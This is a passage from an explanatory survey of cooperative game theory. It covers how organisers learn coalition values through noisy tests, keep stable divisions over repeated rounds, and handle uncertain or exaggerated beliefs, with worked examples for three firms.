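| Every smaller coalition equally often | A slack of 30 is possible | Stable on average | 1,056 |
| One joining order | The game is convex | No coalition more than 6 short on average | 7,000 |
| An order and its reverse | The margin is at least 10 | Stable on average | 23,000 |
| Common-Points-Picking, cyclic orders | The game is strictly convex | Stable on average | 245,000 |
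| Common-Points-Picking, ABC and its neighbours | The game is strictly convex | Stable on average | 10 million |

With 20 players, however, the cyclic orders involve only 380 of the more than one million smaller coalitions, and the other methods based on joining orders involve even fewer.

Testing every coalition equally often is not always the best use of a budget. According to the lower bound that Poiani and colleagues use, a method has to collect enough evidence to rule out every set of averages under which its answer would be wrong. A method needs the fewest tests when it aims for the correct answer that is easiest to confirm. They don't apply this to the core, but the calculation for the three firms is short if the pairs have normal noise with a known standard deviation of 40 and single firms are known to earn nothing.

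To confirm a division, the organiser must rule out that some pair's average is higher than its payment. The number of tests that a pair needs is proportional to 1/s², where s is its slack. For small δ, the total is about

2 × 40² × log(1/δ) × (sum of 1/s² over the three pairs).

The sum is smallest when all three slacks are 30, which makes (50, 40, 30) the easiest division to confirm. At δ = 5% it takes about 32 tests, split equally among the pairs. The Shapley value takes about 34, with 45% of them on AB, which has the least slack, and 23% on BC, which has the most. The division (70, 30, 20) takes about 108, nearly all of them on BC. These figures are rough because the formula is exact only as δ approaches zero, but they show that the organiser should spend most of her tests on the coalitions with the least slack.

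Poiani and colleagues also give a method that reaches this lower bound as δ shrinks. It repeatedly works out the best proportions for its current estimates, tests in those proportions, and steers its provisional answers towards a single answer. The method requires the set of correct answers to vary smoothly enough with the averages, which an organiser would have to check for her own game. Computing the proportions for 20 players could also be a serious problem.

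### Games that are not convex

If the game isn't convex, the methods based on joining orders can give the wrong answer without warning. The three firms' game is non-convex if, for example, they earn only 80 together. With the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, the average of the marginal vectors is then (30, 30, 20), which gives A and B exactly the 60 they could earn together. With the other three orders, it is about (33.3, 23.3, 23.3), which leaves A and B 3.3 short. The algorithm would stop in both cases, because its boxes shrink whether or not the marginal vectors are in the core. Three firms could notice the problem by comparing the averages, but with 20 players, the orders involve so few coalitions that the test results might never contradict convexity.

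Unless the game is known to be convex or to have some similar structure, an untested coalition could always be worth more than its members receive. Tran and colleagues point out that using the distributionally robust core with one observation per round would therefore take at least about 2ⁿ tests for n players. Knowing other facts, such as that B and C can't work together without A, can reduce this number.

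The organiser can also test divisions instead of coalitions. In *On the Complexity of Trial and Error* (2012), nobody knows the coalition values, but she can propose a division and learn either that it is in the core or which condition it breaks. If she proposes (20, 30, 70) to the three firms, A and B object, and she learns that they can earn more than 50 together, but not that they can earn 60. The paper shows that such answers are enough to run the ellipsoid method, which either finds a core division or proves that none exists, even if the game isn't convex.

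The result requires a limit on the number of digits in each value, such as knowing that a is a whole number of hundredths. This limit also allows the method to find a core that is a single point. The players must also answer correctly, so they have to know what they could earn and report it honestly. Firms that judged a proposal by one good year would often object to a stable division, and A and B might object to a division that already pays them enough, hoping for more.

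### Choosing tests when one is enough for each coalition

If coalition values are fixed, the organiser only has to choose which ones to test. Úradník and colleagues study which tests most reduce the excess in players' optimistic Shapley claims. Their organiser knows each single player's value, the total, and which kinds of games are likely, but can run only a few tests.

The excess is a weighted sum of the ranges of the unknown values, where a coalition of size s has weight s!(n − s)!/n!. In the three-firm game, every pair has weight 1/3. If the firms know only that the game is superadditive, each pair's range is 120, so the excess starts at 120 and falls by 40 with each pair they test, in any order.

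The choice matters much more in larger groups. The weights of all coalitions of a given size add up to 1, so with 20 players, the 20 coalitions of 19 together have as much weight as the 184,756 coalitions of ten. This helps explain why, in randomly generated convex games with five players, the methods Úradník and colleagues compared mostly chose coalitions of four, and why five tests reduced the excess by about 99%. When they tested every coalition missing exactly one player, the remaining excess was small and shrank as the number of players grew.

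They also tried a factory game, in which one player owns the factory and each worker adds 1 to the value of any coalition that includes the owner. The organiser doesn't know who the owner is. Large coalitions were again the best choice at first, but a method given the owner's identity in advance did better by including smaller ones. A program that learned to choose each test based on the earlier results started with large coalitions and later came close to that method.

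Finding the best set of tests takes a lot of computation. For five players and up to 12 tests, it took about 60 hours on 15 processor cores, and Úradník and colleagues estimated that six players would take more than 100 years. Choosing the best next test each time, without looking further ahead, worked about as well in their experiments, although it isn't always optimal.

*Active Value Querying to Minimize Additive Error in Subadditive Set Function Learning* (Černý, Úradník and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to subadditive costs, where serving two separate groups together never costs more than serving them separately. It measures the total width of the ranges over all coalitions and shows how further assumptions narrow those ranges. Suppose serving any one of 20 customers costs 1 and serving all of them also costs 1. If adding a customer never lowers the cost, every group must cost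 exactly 1, and no more tests are needed. Without that assumption, a group of ten might cost as much as 10, and the total width grows exponentially with the number of customers.

These methods choose tests to narrow the ranges, not to find a stable division. If the values were random, the organiser would have to repeat each test many times, and she would do better to test mainly the coalitions that might leave.

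## Adjusting payments and partnerships over repeated rounds

Firms that expect to work together for years can correct the division of rewards over time. They can track what each pair has received and what it could have earned alone, then raise payments to any pair that has received less. Firms that haven't settled on partners can also learn by trying one another out and switching when they find something better.

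### Keeping a running account

A coalition's accumulated surplus is the total its members have received so far, minus what the coalition could have earned alone over the same rounds. Suppose the pairs always earn 60, 50 and 40, and the three firms begin with the poor division (20, 20, 80). A and B together receive 40 a round when they could earn 60, so their surplus after four rounds is -80. If the firms then switch to (45, 40, 35), A and B together receive 85 a round, 25 more than they could earn alone, and after four more rounds their surplus is 20.

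| Accumulated surplus | AB | AC | BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| After four rounds at (20, 20, 80) | −80 | 200 | 240 |
| After four more rounds at (45, 40, 35) | 20 | 320 | 380 |
| Or after two more rounds at (60, 60, 0) | 40 | 220 | 280 |

The last row shows a faster repayment. C has already received so much that the firms can pay it nothing for two rounds. Even then, AC and BC receive 60 a round, which is more than either could earn alone.

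The firms may also want the average payments to reach a particular division, such as the Shapley value. They then need to keep a running balance of how much each firm has been overpaid or underpaid. After the four poor rounds, A has received 100 less than it would have under (45, 40, 35), B 80 less and C 180 more. If no payment can be negative, they can take back at most 35 a round from C. Correcting the balances therefore takes six rounds, five at about (64.4, 55.6, 0) and one at about (47.8, 42.2, 30), after which the average over all ten rounds is (45, 40, 35).

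### Steering when the values fluctuate

Dario Bauso and several co-authors developed rules of this kind for coalition values that change from round to round. In *Robust Dynamic Cooperative Games*, Bauso and Timmer (2009) give the example of shops that share a delivery truck. A trip costs 7 however many shops it serves, and a shop without a delivery loses 1 for each unit it can't sell. If three shops need 5, 7 and 4 units, acting separately costs them 16 and sharing the truck costs 7, so they save 9. If they need 2, 1 and 3 units, the truck isn't worth sending even for all three, so they save nothing. The warehouse has to decide how to share the cost before it knows the week's demand.

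Whoever sets the payments in this model sees only the accounts up to the previous round, and the rule corrects any discrepancy in them. This amounts to paying out a fixed linear function of the previous round's values. Bauso and Timmer show that the Shapley value is one such function, so the three firms could pay out the previous year's Shapley value each year.

Suppose exactly one pair does well each year, and each pair is equally likely to be the one. That pair earns 40 more than its average, while the other two each earn 20 less than theirs. As before, no fixed division is stable every year, but each year's game has a stable division, and in this example its Shapley value is stable.

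| Pair that did well last year | Last year's values (AB, AC, BC) | This year's payments (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| AB | 100, 30, 20 | (55, 50, 15) |
| AC | 40, 90, 20 | (55, 20, 45) |
| BC | 40, 30, 80 | (25, 50, 45) |

The payments average (45, 40, 35). Each year's payments cover what every pair could have earned the year before, so a pair can be behind by at most the latest year's value minus what it received in the first year. If the firms start with (45, 40, 35), AB is never more than 15 behind, however long the partnership lasts. If they paid (45, 40, 35) every year instead, three good years in a row for AB would leave it 45 behind.

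If the total also varies, the firms pay out the previous year's total each year. If the total is either 160 or 80 and the first payment is 120, they will sometimes be overdrawn by 40, so they need a reserve or a lender.

### What the convergence results require

Bauso and Timmer (2012) prove a general version of this argument in *On robustness and dynamics in (un)balanced coalitional games*. Part of each round's payment covers the previous round's values, and the rest reduces discrepancies left from earlier rounds. After enough rounds, no coalition's average payment falls short of its average value by more than ε/k, where k is the number of rounds and ε is the largest value any coalition can have. For the three firms, ε is 120, so after 24 rounds no pair would be more than 5 short on average.

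This guarantee holds for any sequence of values, but only if every possible round has a stable division with some room to spare, within the limits the group sets on payments. The independent swings of 40 fail that condition, because all three pairs sometimes have a good year together. The 2009 paper states without proof that the delivery example meets the condition. Any actual set of demands gives a stable division, since the cost of serving a group is the smaller of 7 and its total demand, which makes the savings game convex. But the paper gives each coalition's savings a separate range, and those ranges allow combinations that no demands could produce, such as two shops saving 5 together while all three save nothing, which leaves no stable division.

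When some rounds have no stable division, the players can still aim for the core of the average game. Bauso, Reddy and Başar (2011), in *Lyapunov stochastic stability and control of robust dynamic coalitional games*, make these assumptions:

- The core of the average game is non-empty.
- Payments stay within fixed limits.
- The planner knows every coalition's long-run average value, but not the probabilities behind it.
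- The fluctuations are independent of the current state of the accounts.

If the planner sees the size of each discrepancy, the average payments converge with probability 1 to whichever core division the planner chose in advance. If the planner sees only whether each coalition is ahead of or behind its planned surplus, the average payments still converge to the core, but not necessarily to the chosen division.

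The planner already knows a division in the core of the average game and could pay it every round. Bauso and colleagues raise this objection and answer that their rules also meet the coalitions' demands on average, which suits patient players. The fixed division would do that too, but less steadily. With independent swings of 40, AB's accumulated surplus under a fixed (45, 40, 35) would be about 2,500 after 100 years, plus or minus 400, and this spread grows with the square root of time. An adjusting rule tries to hold the spread roughly constant.

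In their theorem, the discrepancy shrinks to zero because payments and values change continuously, so each moment's surprise is negligible. Firms that settle once a year will always have the latest year's surprise in their accounts. Bauso and Timmer (2012) address this by making payments increasingly frequent. In their simulation with ten payments per round and generous limits, the discrepancy stayed below 0.4 for a three-player game worth 12. With tighter limits it exceeded 0.4 in places, although the average payments still reached their target.

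The larger difficulty is that the planner must know the average values. In *Learning for allocations in the long-run average core*, Bauso and Reddy drew 40,000 games at random, and the average payments came within about 0.01 of the target in a game worth 10. But their rule was given the correct averages, and they left learning them for later work. The 2009 paper suggests replacing the averages with running estimates and updating the rule as they change, but it doesn't work out how fast this would converge.

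Bauso and Nedić (2011), in *Dynamic Coalitional TU Games*, use running averages in a bargaining procedure close to the one Raja and Grammatico later studied. If no division is stable in every round, the players test proposals against each coalition's average value so far. The proposals converge with probability 1 to one division in the core of the average game, provided that core has some room and the players communicate often enough. The players receive a single payment once they agree, and nothing before then.

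Repeated payments can also be used to compute a division when the coalition values are fixed and known. In *Allocation processes in cooperative games*, Lehrer studied processes that give the whole budget at each stage to one player, chosen by a measure of its contribution. In some of these processes, the players' shares of the total paid out converge to the Shapley value or one of its relatives, and other processes converge to the core or least core. To reach (45, 40, 35), for example, A would have to receive the whole 120 in an average of nine out of every 24 rounds, B in eight and C in seven.

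### Whether an underpaid coalition would wait

A and B might not accept four rounds at (20, 20, 80). Suppose they value a payment next round at a fraction δ of the same payment now. If the agreement ends after eight rounds, they lose 20 in each of the first four and gain 25 in each of the last four, so staying is worthwhile only if 25δ⁴ is at least 20, which requires δ to be at least 0.946. If the better division lasts forever, 0.816 is enough. In both cases they must also trust C to accept the lower payment later.

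The accounts are a poor guide to whether a pair will leave, because the pair compares future payments and can't recover past ones. After the four poor rounds, A and B would stay for 85 a round even if nobody recognised the debt of 80. But B and C's surplus of 240 would not keep them from leaving if the firms began paying them 30 a round. A rule that only kept accounts from falling below zero would allow this for 24 rounds, but B and C would leave in the first round to earn 40. Although the group can repay a coalition it has underpaid, it can't count on recovering an overpayment.

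Lehrer and Scarsini (2012), in *On the Core of Dynamic Cooperative Games*, separate these two ideas. A sequence of divisions is in the fair core if, for every coalition, the discounted value of its payments is at least the discounted value of what it could have earned on its own. It is in the stable core if no coalition can do better by leaving at any point and operating on its own from then on. Lehrer and Scarsini's games never end, but an eight-round agreement shows the difference. Suppose the firms receive (45, 40, 35) for four rounds and (20, 20, 80) for the next four. A and B gain overall at any discount rate, so the sequence is fair, but it is never stable because they would do better by leaving before the fifth round. With the order reversed, the agreement is both fair and stable if δ is at least 0.946.

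They also define a credible core, which considers only credible departures, much like Habis and Herings's weak sequential core. A and B's threat is credible here because neither could earn anything alone.

In Lehrer and Scarsini's model, coalition values can depend on past payments, which the surplus-tracking rules exclude. In their example, firms need money to maintain their equipment, and a firm's productivity is multiplied each round by γ^(1/(1 + x)), where x is its last payment and γ is below 1. If γ is 0.8, a firm that received nothing keeps 80% of its productivity, and one that received 3 keeps about 95%. Underpaying A and B now and compensating them later could leave less to share, because their equipment would run down in the meantime.

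### Choosing partners while learning about them

The firms may not be committed to one another. Georgios Chalkiadakis and Craig Boutilier modelled players who form and re-form coalitions without knowing one another's abilities. Each player has a type, which represents its abilities, and the others assign probabilities to its possible types. After a coalition works together, its members see what it earned and update these probabilities with Bayes' rule.

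Suppose A thinks there is a 10% chance that C is a strong partner. The pair earns a large reward in four rounds out of five if C is strong, and in one out of five if C is weak. One large reward raises A's probability that C is strong to 31%, and a second raises it to 64%.

A must also decide whether learning C's type is worth earning less at first. Take the simpler case in which one round is enough to reveal it. A can earn 60 with B and keep half, which is 30. With C, the pair earns 100 if C is strong, which has a 10% chance, and 30 if not. That averages 37, so A's half is 18.5, which is 11.5 less than A would get with B. If C turns out to be strong, A gains 20 in each later round, so the 10% chance of this is worth an average of 2 a round. A should try C only if at least six more rounds will follow.

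That calculation assumes C will still accept half afterwards. If C proved strong and then asked for 70 of the 100, A would be no better off than with B and would have no reason to pay for the trial. C could instead pay for it by taking a smaller share in the first round. Tran and colleagues assume that an organiser directs the tests. Such an organiser can order the trial, but when players choose their own partners, one of them has to volunteer to bear the cost.

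Chalkiadakis and Boutilier have players plan ahead and count the value of information as part of the payoff. Exact planning quickly becomes impossible as the number of players and rounds grows, so they use approximations, such as looking one round ahead or estimating how much it would help to know a partner's type for certain.

Under their stability test, the Bayesian core, an agreement is stable if no coalition expects to do better given what its members believe. If A and B both underrate C, their partnership can pass this test indefinitely, because they never work with C and so never learn that they are wrong. Jiang, Roozbehani and Dahleh (2017), in *Coalitional game with opinion exchange*, object that learning by repetition does not help if the game is played once or changes faster than the players can learn. They add that an earlier bargaining procedure for reaching the Bayesian core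 gives no guidance when that core is empty.

### Measuring mistakes by the subsidy they would need

Learning theorists judge a method by its regret, which is how much less it earns while learning than it could have earned with full knowledge. In matching markets, where players on one side pair up with players on the other, it isn't obvious how to measure regret, because there can be several stable matchings and one that is good for buyers may be bad for sellers. Athanasopoulos and Dimitrakakis (2025) recount in *Learning in Matching Games with Bandit Feedback* that some researchers compared each player's partner with its best or worst partner in any stable matching. One natural method had low regret against the worst partner, but its inventors proved that it could not guarantee low regret against the best.

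Meena Jagadeesan and colleagues proposed another measure in 2021, called subset instability. It is the smallest total subsidy that would ensure no player would rather be unmatched and no pair would rather be matched with each other. The cost of stability is a similar subsidy, but it assumes the best possible payments, whereas subset instability uses the matching and payments the platform chose.

Suppose suppliers P and Q can each work with shop R or shop S. P and R would earn a profit of 10 together, P and S 8, Q and R 8, and Q and S 2. Partners can divide their profit in any way.

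| Matching | Payments (P, Q, R, S) | Total profit | Subsidy needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| P with R, Q with S | (5, 1, 5, 1) | 12 | 4 |
| P with S, Q with R | (4, 4, 4, 4) | 16 | 2 |
| P with S, Q with R | (5, 3, 5, 3) | 16 | 0 |

In the first row, P and S together receive 6 but could earn 8, and the same is true of Q and R, so each pair needs a subsidy of 2. The total subsidy of 4 equals the profit lost by choosing the wrong matching. In the second row, the matching is right, but P and R together receive 8 and could earn 10. A measure based only on total profit would count no regret in this row, even though the payments are wrong.

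Without transfers, a smaller subsidy can be enough. In the second row, if every pair had to split its profit equally, P and R would each gain 1 by leaving together. A subsidy of 1 to P would remove its reason to leave, and R can't leave without P. With transfers, R could offer P part of its own gain, so the subsidy has to cover the whole gap of 2.

Athanasopoulos and Dimitrakakis extend the version without transfers to matched partners who play a game against each other. Each pair's game is zero-sum, so one partner's gain is the other's loss. The players don't know the payoffs. In each round, a platform matches them, and each player sees its own noisy reward and its partner's action.

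Their method adds a margin to each estimated payoff, which shrinks as players gain experience of that combination of partner and actions. An unfamiliar partner therefore looks attractive until someone has tried it often enough. The players rank their possible partners by these optimistic estimates, and the platform computes a stable matching from the rankings with the Gale–Shapley procedure, in which one side proposes and the other keeps the best offer so far.

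Over T rounds, the total subsidy needed is at most of order √(Tmkpa), ignoring logarithms, where p and a are the numbers of players on the two sides, and m and k are the numbers of actions available to them. With ten players on each side and one action each, the average subsidy per round is about 10/√T, so it falls to 0.1 after about 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants. With three actions each, this takes about 90,000 rounds.

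These results do not cover partners who bargain over value they create together, because a zero-sum match has nothing extra to share. The method also relies on players reporting their preferences truthfully and knowing in advance what being unmatched is worth to them.

### Learning stable groups from a log

Trial partnerships may be too costly or risky. Cohen (2026), in *Offline Learning of Nash Stable Coalition Structures with Possibly Overlapping Coalitions*, considers a consulting firm that assigns staff to projects using only a log of past projects and the ratings colleagues gave afterwards. Consultants can be on several teams at once and don't pay each other. Any two consultants have a mutual value, which can differ between, say, finance and logistics projects. Each person's benefit from a team is the sum of their mutual values with the other members.

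Cohen looks for groupings that are Nash stable, meaning that no single person would gain by changing teams. At least one always exists in this model. When someone moves and gains 1, their old and new colleagues also gain a combined 1, because the values are mutual. Every move that benefits the mover therefore raises the total benefit. The number of groupings is finite, so such moves must eventually stop.

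Nash stability is a much weaker requirement than the core. With 20 consultants each on one of three teams, there are only 40 single moves to check, compared with more than a million possible coalitions. But a Nash stable grouping may still give two consultants a reason to leave together, and it can be unrelated to people's preferences. For example, if everyone picks a single team at random, and any two people value each other equally in every team, nobody gains by choosing differently.

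The log must contain information about the groupings that would arise if one person moved. If a move would create a finance team of a certain size, for example, the log should include finance teams of that size. Cohen proves that a condition of this kind is necessary and sufficient when the log records each member's rating of each colleague. Without it, no method can guarantee a nearly stable grouping, however many projects the log contains.

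Suppose consultants 1 and 2 work together in finance and consultant 3 works alone in logistics. To know whether this arrangement is stable, the firm must know how 3 would get on with both of the others in finance, and how each of them would get on with 3 in logistics. Records of 3 working with 1 and of 3 working with 2 would help, even if the three had never been on one team, but more records of 1 and 2 in finance would not, however many there were.

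Cohen needs a stricter condition when the log records only each person's overall satisfaction. Suppose person 3 has worked in finance only with both 1 and 2, and 3's average satisfaction was 0.5. The firm then knows what 3 would gain by joining both, but not whether 3 likes both moderately or values 1 at 0.9 and 2 at −0.4. It therefore can't judge a grouping in which 3 would join 1 alone. The stricter condition requires that, for some stable grouping and every single move away from it, the log be about as informative as a long enough record of the grouping that the move would create.

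A log may leave out some pairs entirely, and its average ratings for rarely observed pairs can be inaccurate. If ratings run from −1 to 1 and a pair appears in only 25 projects, its average can typically be off by as much as 0.2, even if the log has thousands of entries. The firm could then move someone because of an apparent advantage that is only noise in the ratings.

### Conflicting beliefs and exaggerated claims

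Players who have worked with different partners end up with different estimates of what each coalition can earn. For this case, Jiang and colleagues use a strict version of the Bayesian core, in which every coalition must receive at least the highest estimate any player has of its earnings, and the payments must add up to no more than the lowest estimate of the total. They prove that if each player's estimates are the truth plus random error, the probability that this core is empty approaches 1 as the number of players grows, even though each player's own estimates describe a convex game. The proof compares the highest estimates with half of the total, so it only works if the errors stay large relative to the reward as the group grows.

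The problem can appear with three players. Suppose the firms agree on the total of 120, but each firm's estimate of each pair's value has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 40. The highest of the three estimates of a pair's value is on average about 34 above the truth. To meet the highest estimates, the three pairs' payments would have to total about 252 on average, but they can total only 240 because each firm belongs to two pairs. Yet each firm, using only its own estimates, would usually find a stable division.

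If the firms shared and averaged their estimates, the typical error would fall to about 23, and the core of the averaged game would be empty less than 2% of the time. Jiang and colleagues prove that averaging always gives a stable division if every player's estimates form a convex game, because an average of convex games is convex.

Averaging gives each player a reason to lie, though. Suppose the firms pay the Shapley value of the averaged estimates, and A adds 15 to its estimates of AB and AC and subtracts 30 from its estimate of BC. The averages for AB and AC rise by 5 and the average for BC falls by 10, so A gains 5 and B and C lose 2.5 each. If all three firms exaggerate in this way, the changes cancel and the payments are the same as if all had been honest. If only two do, the honest firm loses 5.

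Jiang and colleagues add a cost that grows with how much the players' false claims differ, to reflect the way lies undermine trust. In their equilibrium, each player exaggerates its own contribution. It exaggerates more if others trust what they hear and less if it is cautious. The average opinion stays accurate if each player's caution is proportional to its influence. If A's opinion counted for half of the average and the others' for a quarter each, the exaggerations above would no longer cancel, and A would gain 3.75. The cost of lying is an assumption, and without it the players would have no reason to believe one another.

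Running accounts are open to the same kind of lie when nobody outside a coalition can observe its value. If A and B falsely report that together they could have earned 100 each round, when the true figure is 60, a rule that keeps their account above zero will limit C's average payment to 20 instead of 60. C can test the claim only by letting A and B work alone for a while, and they could refuse or blame a poor result on a bad year.
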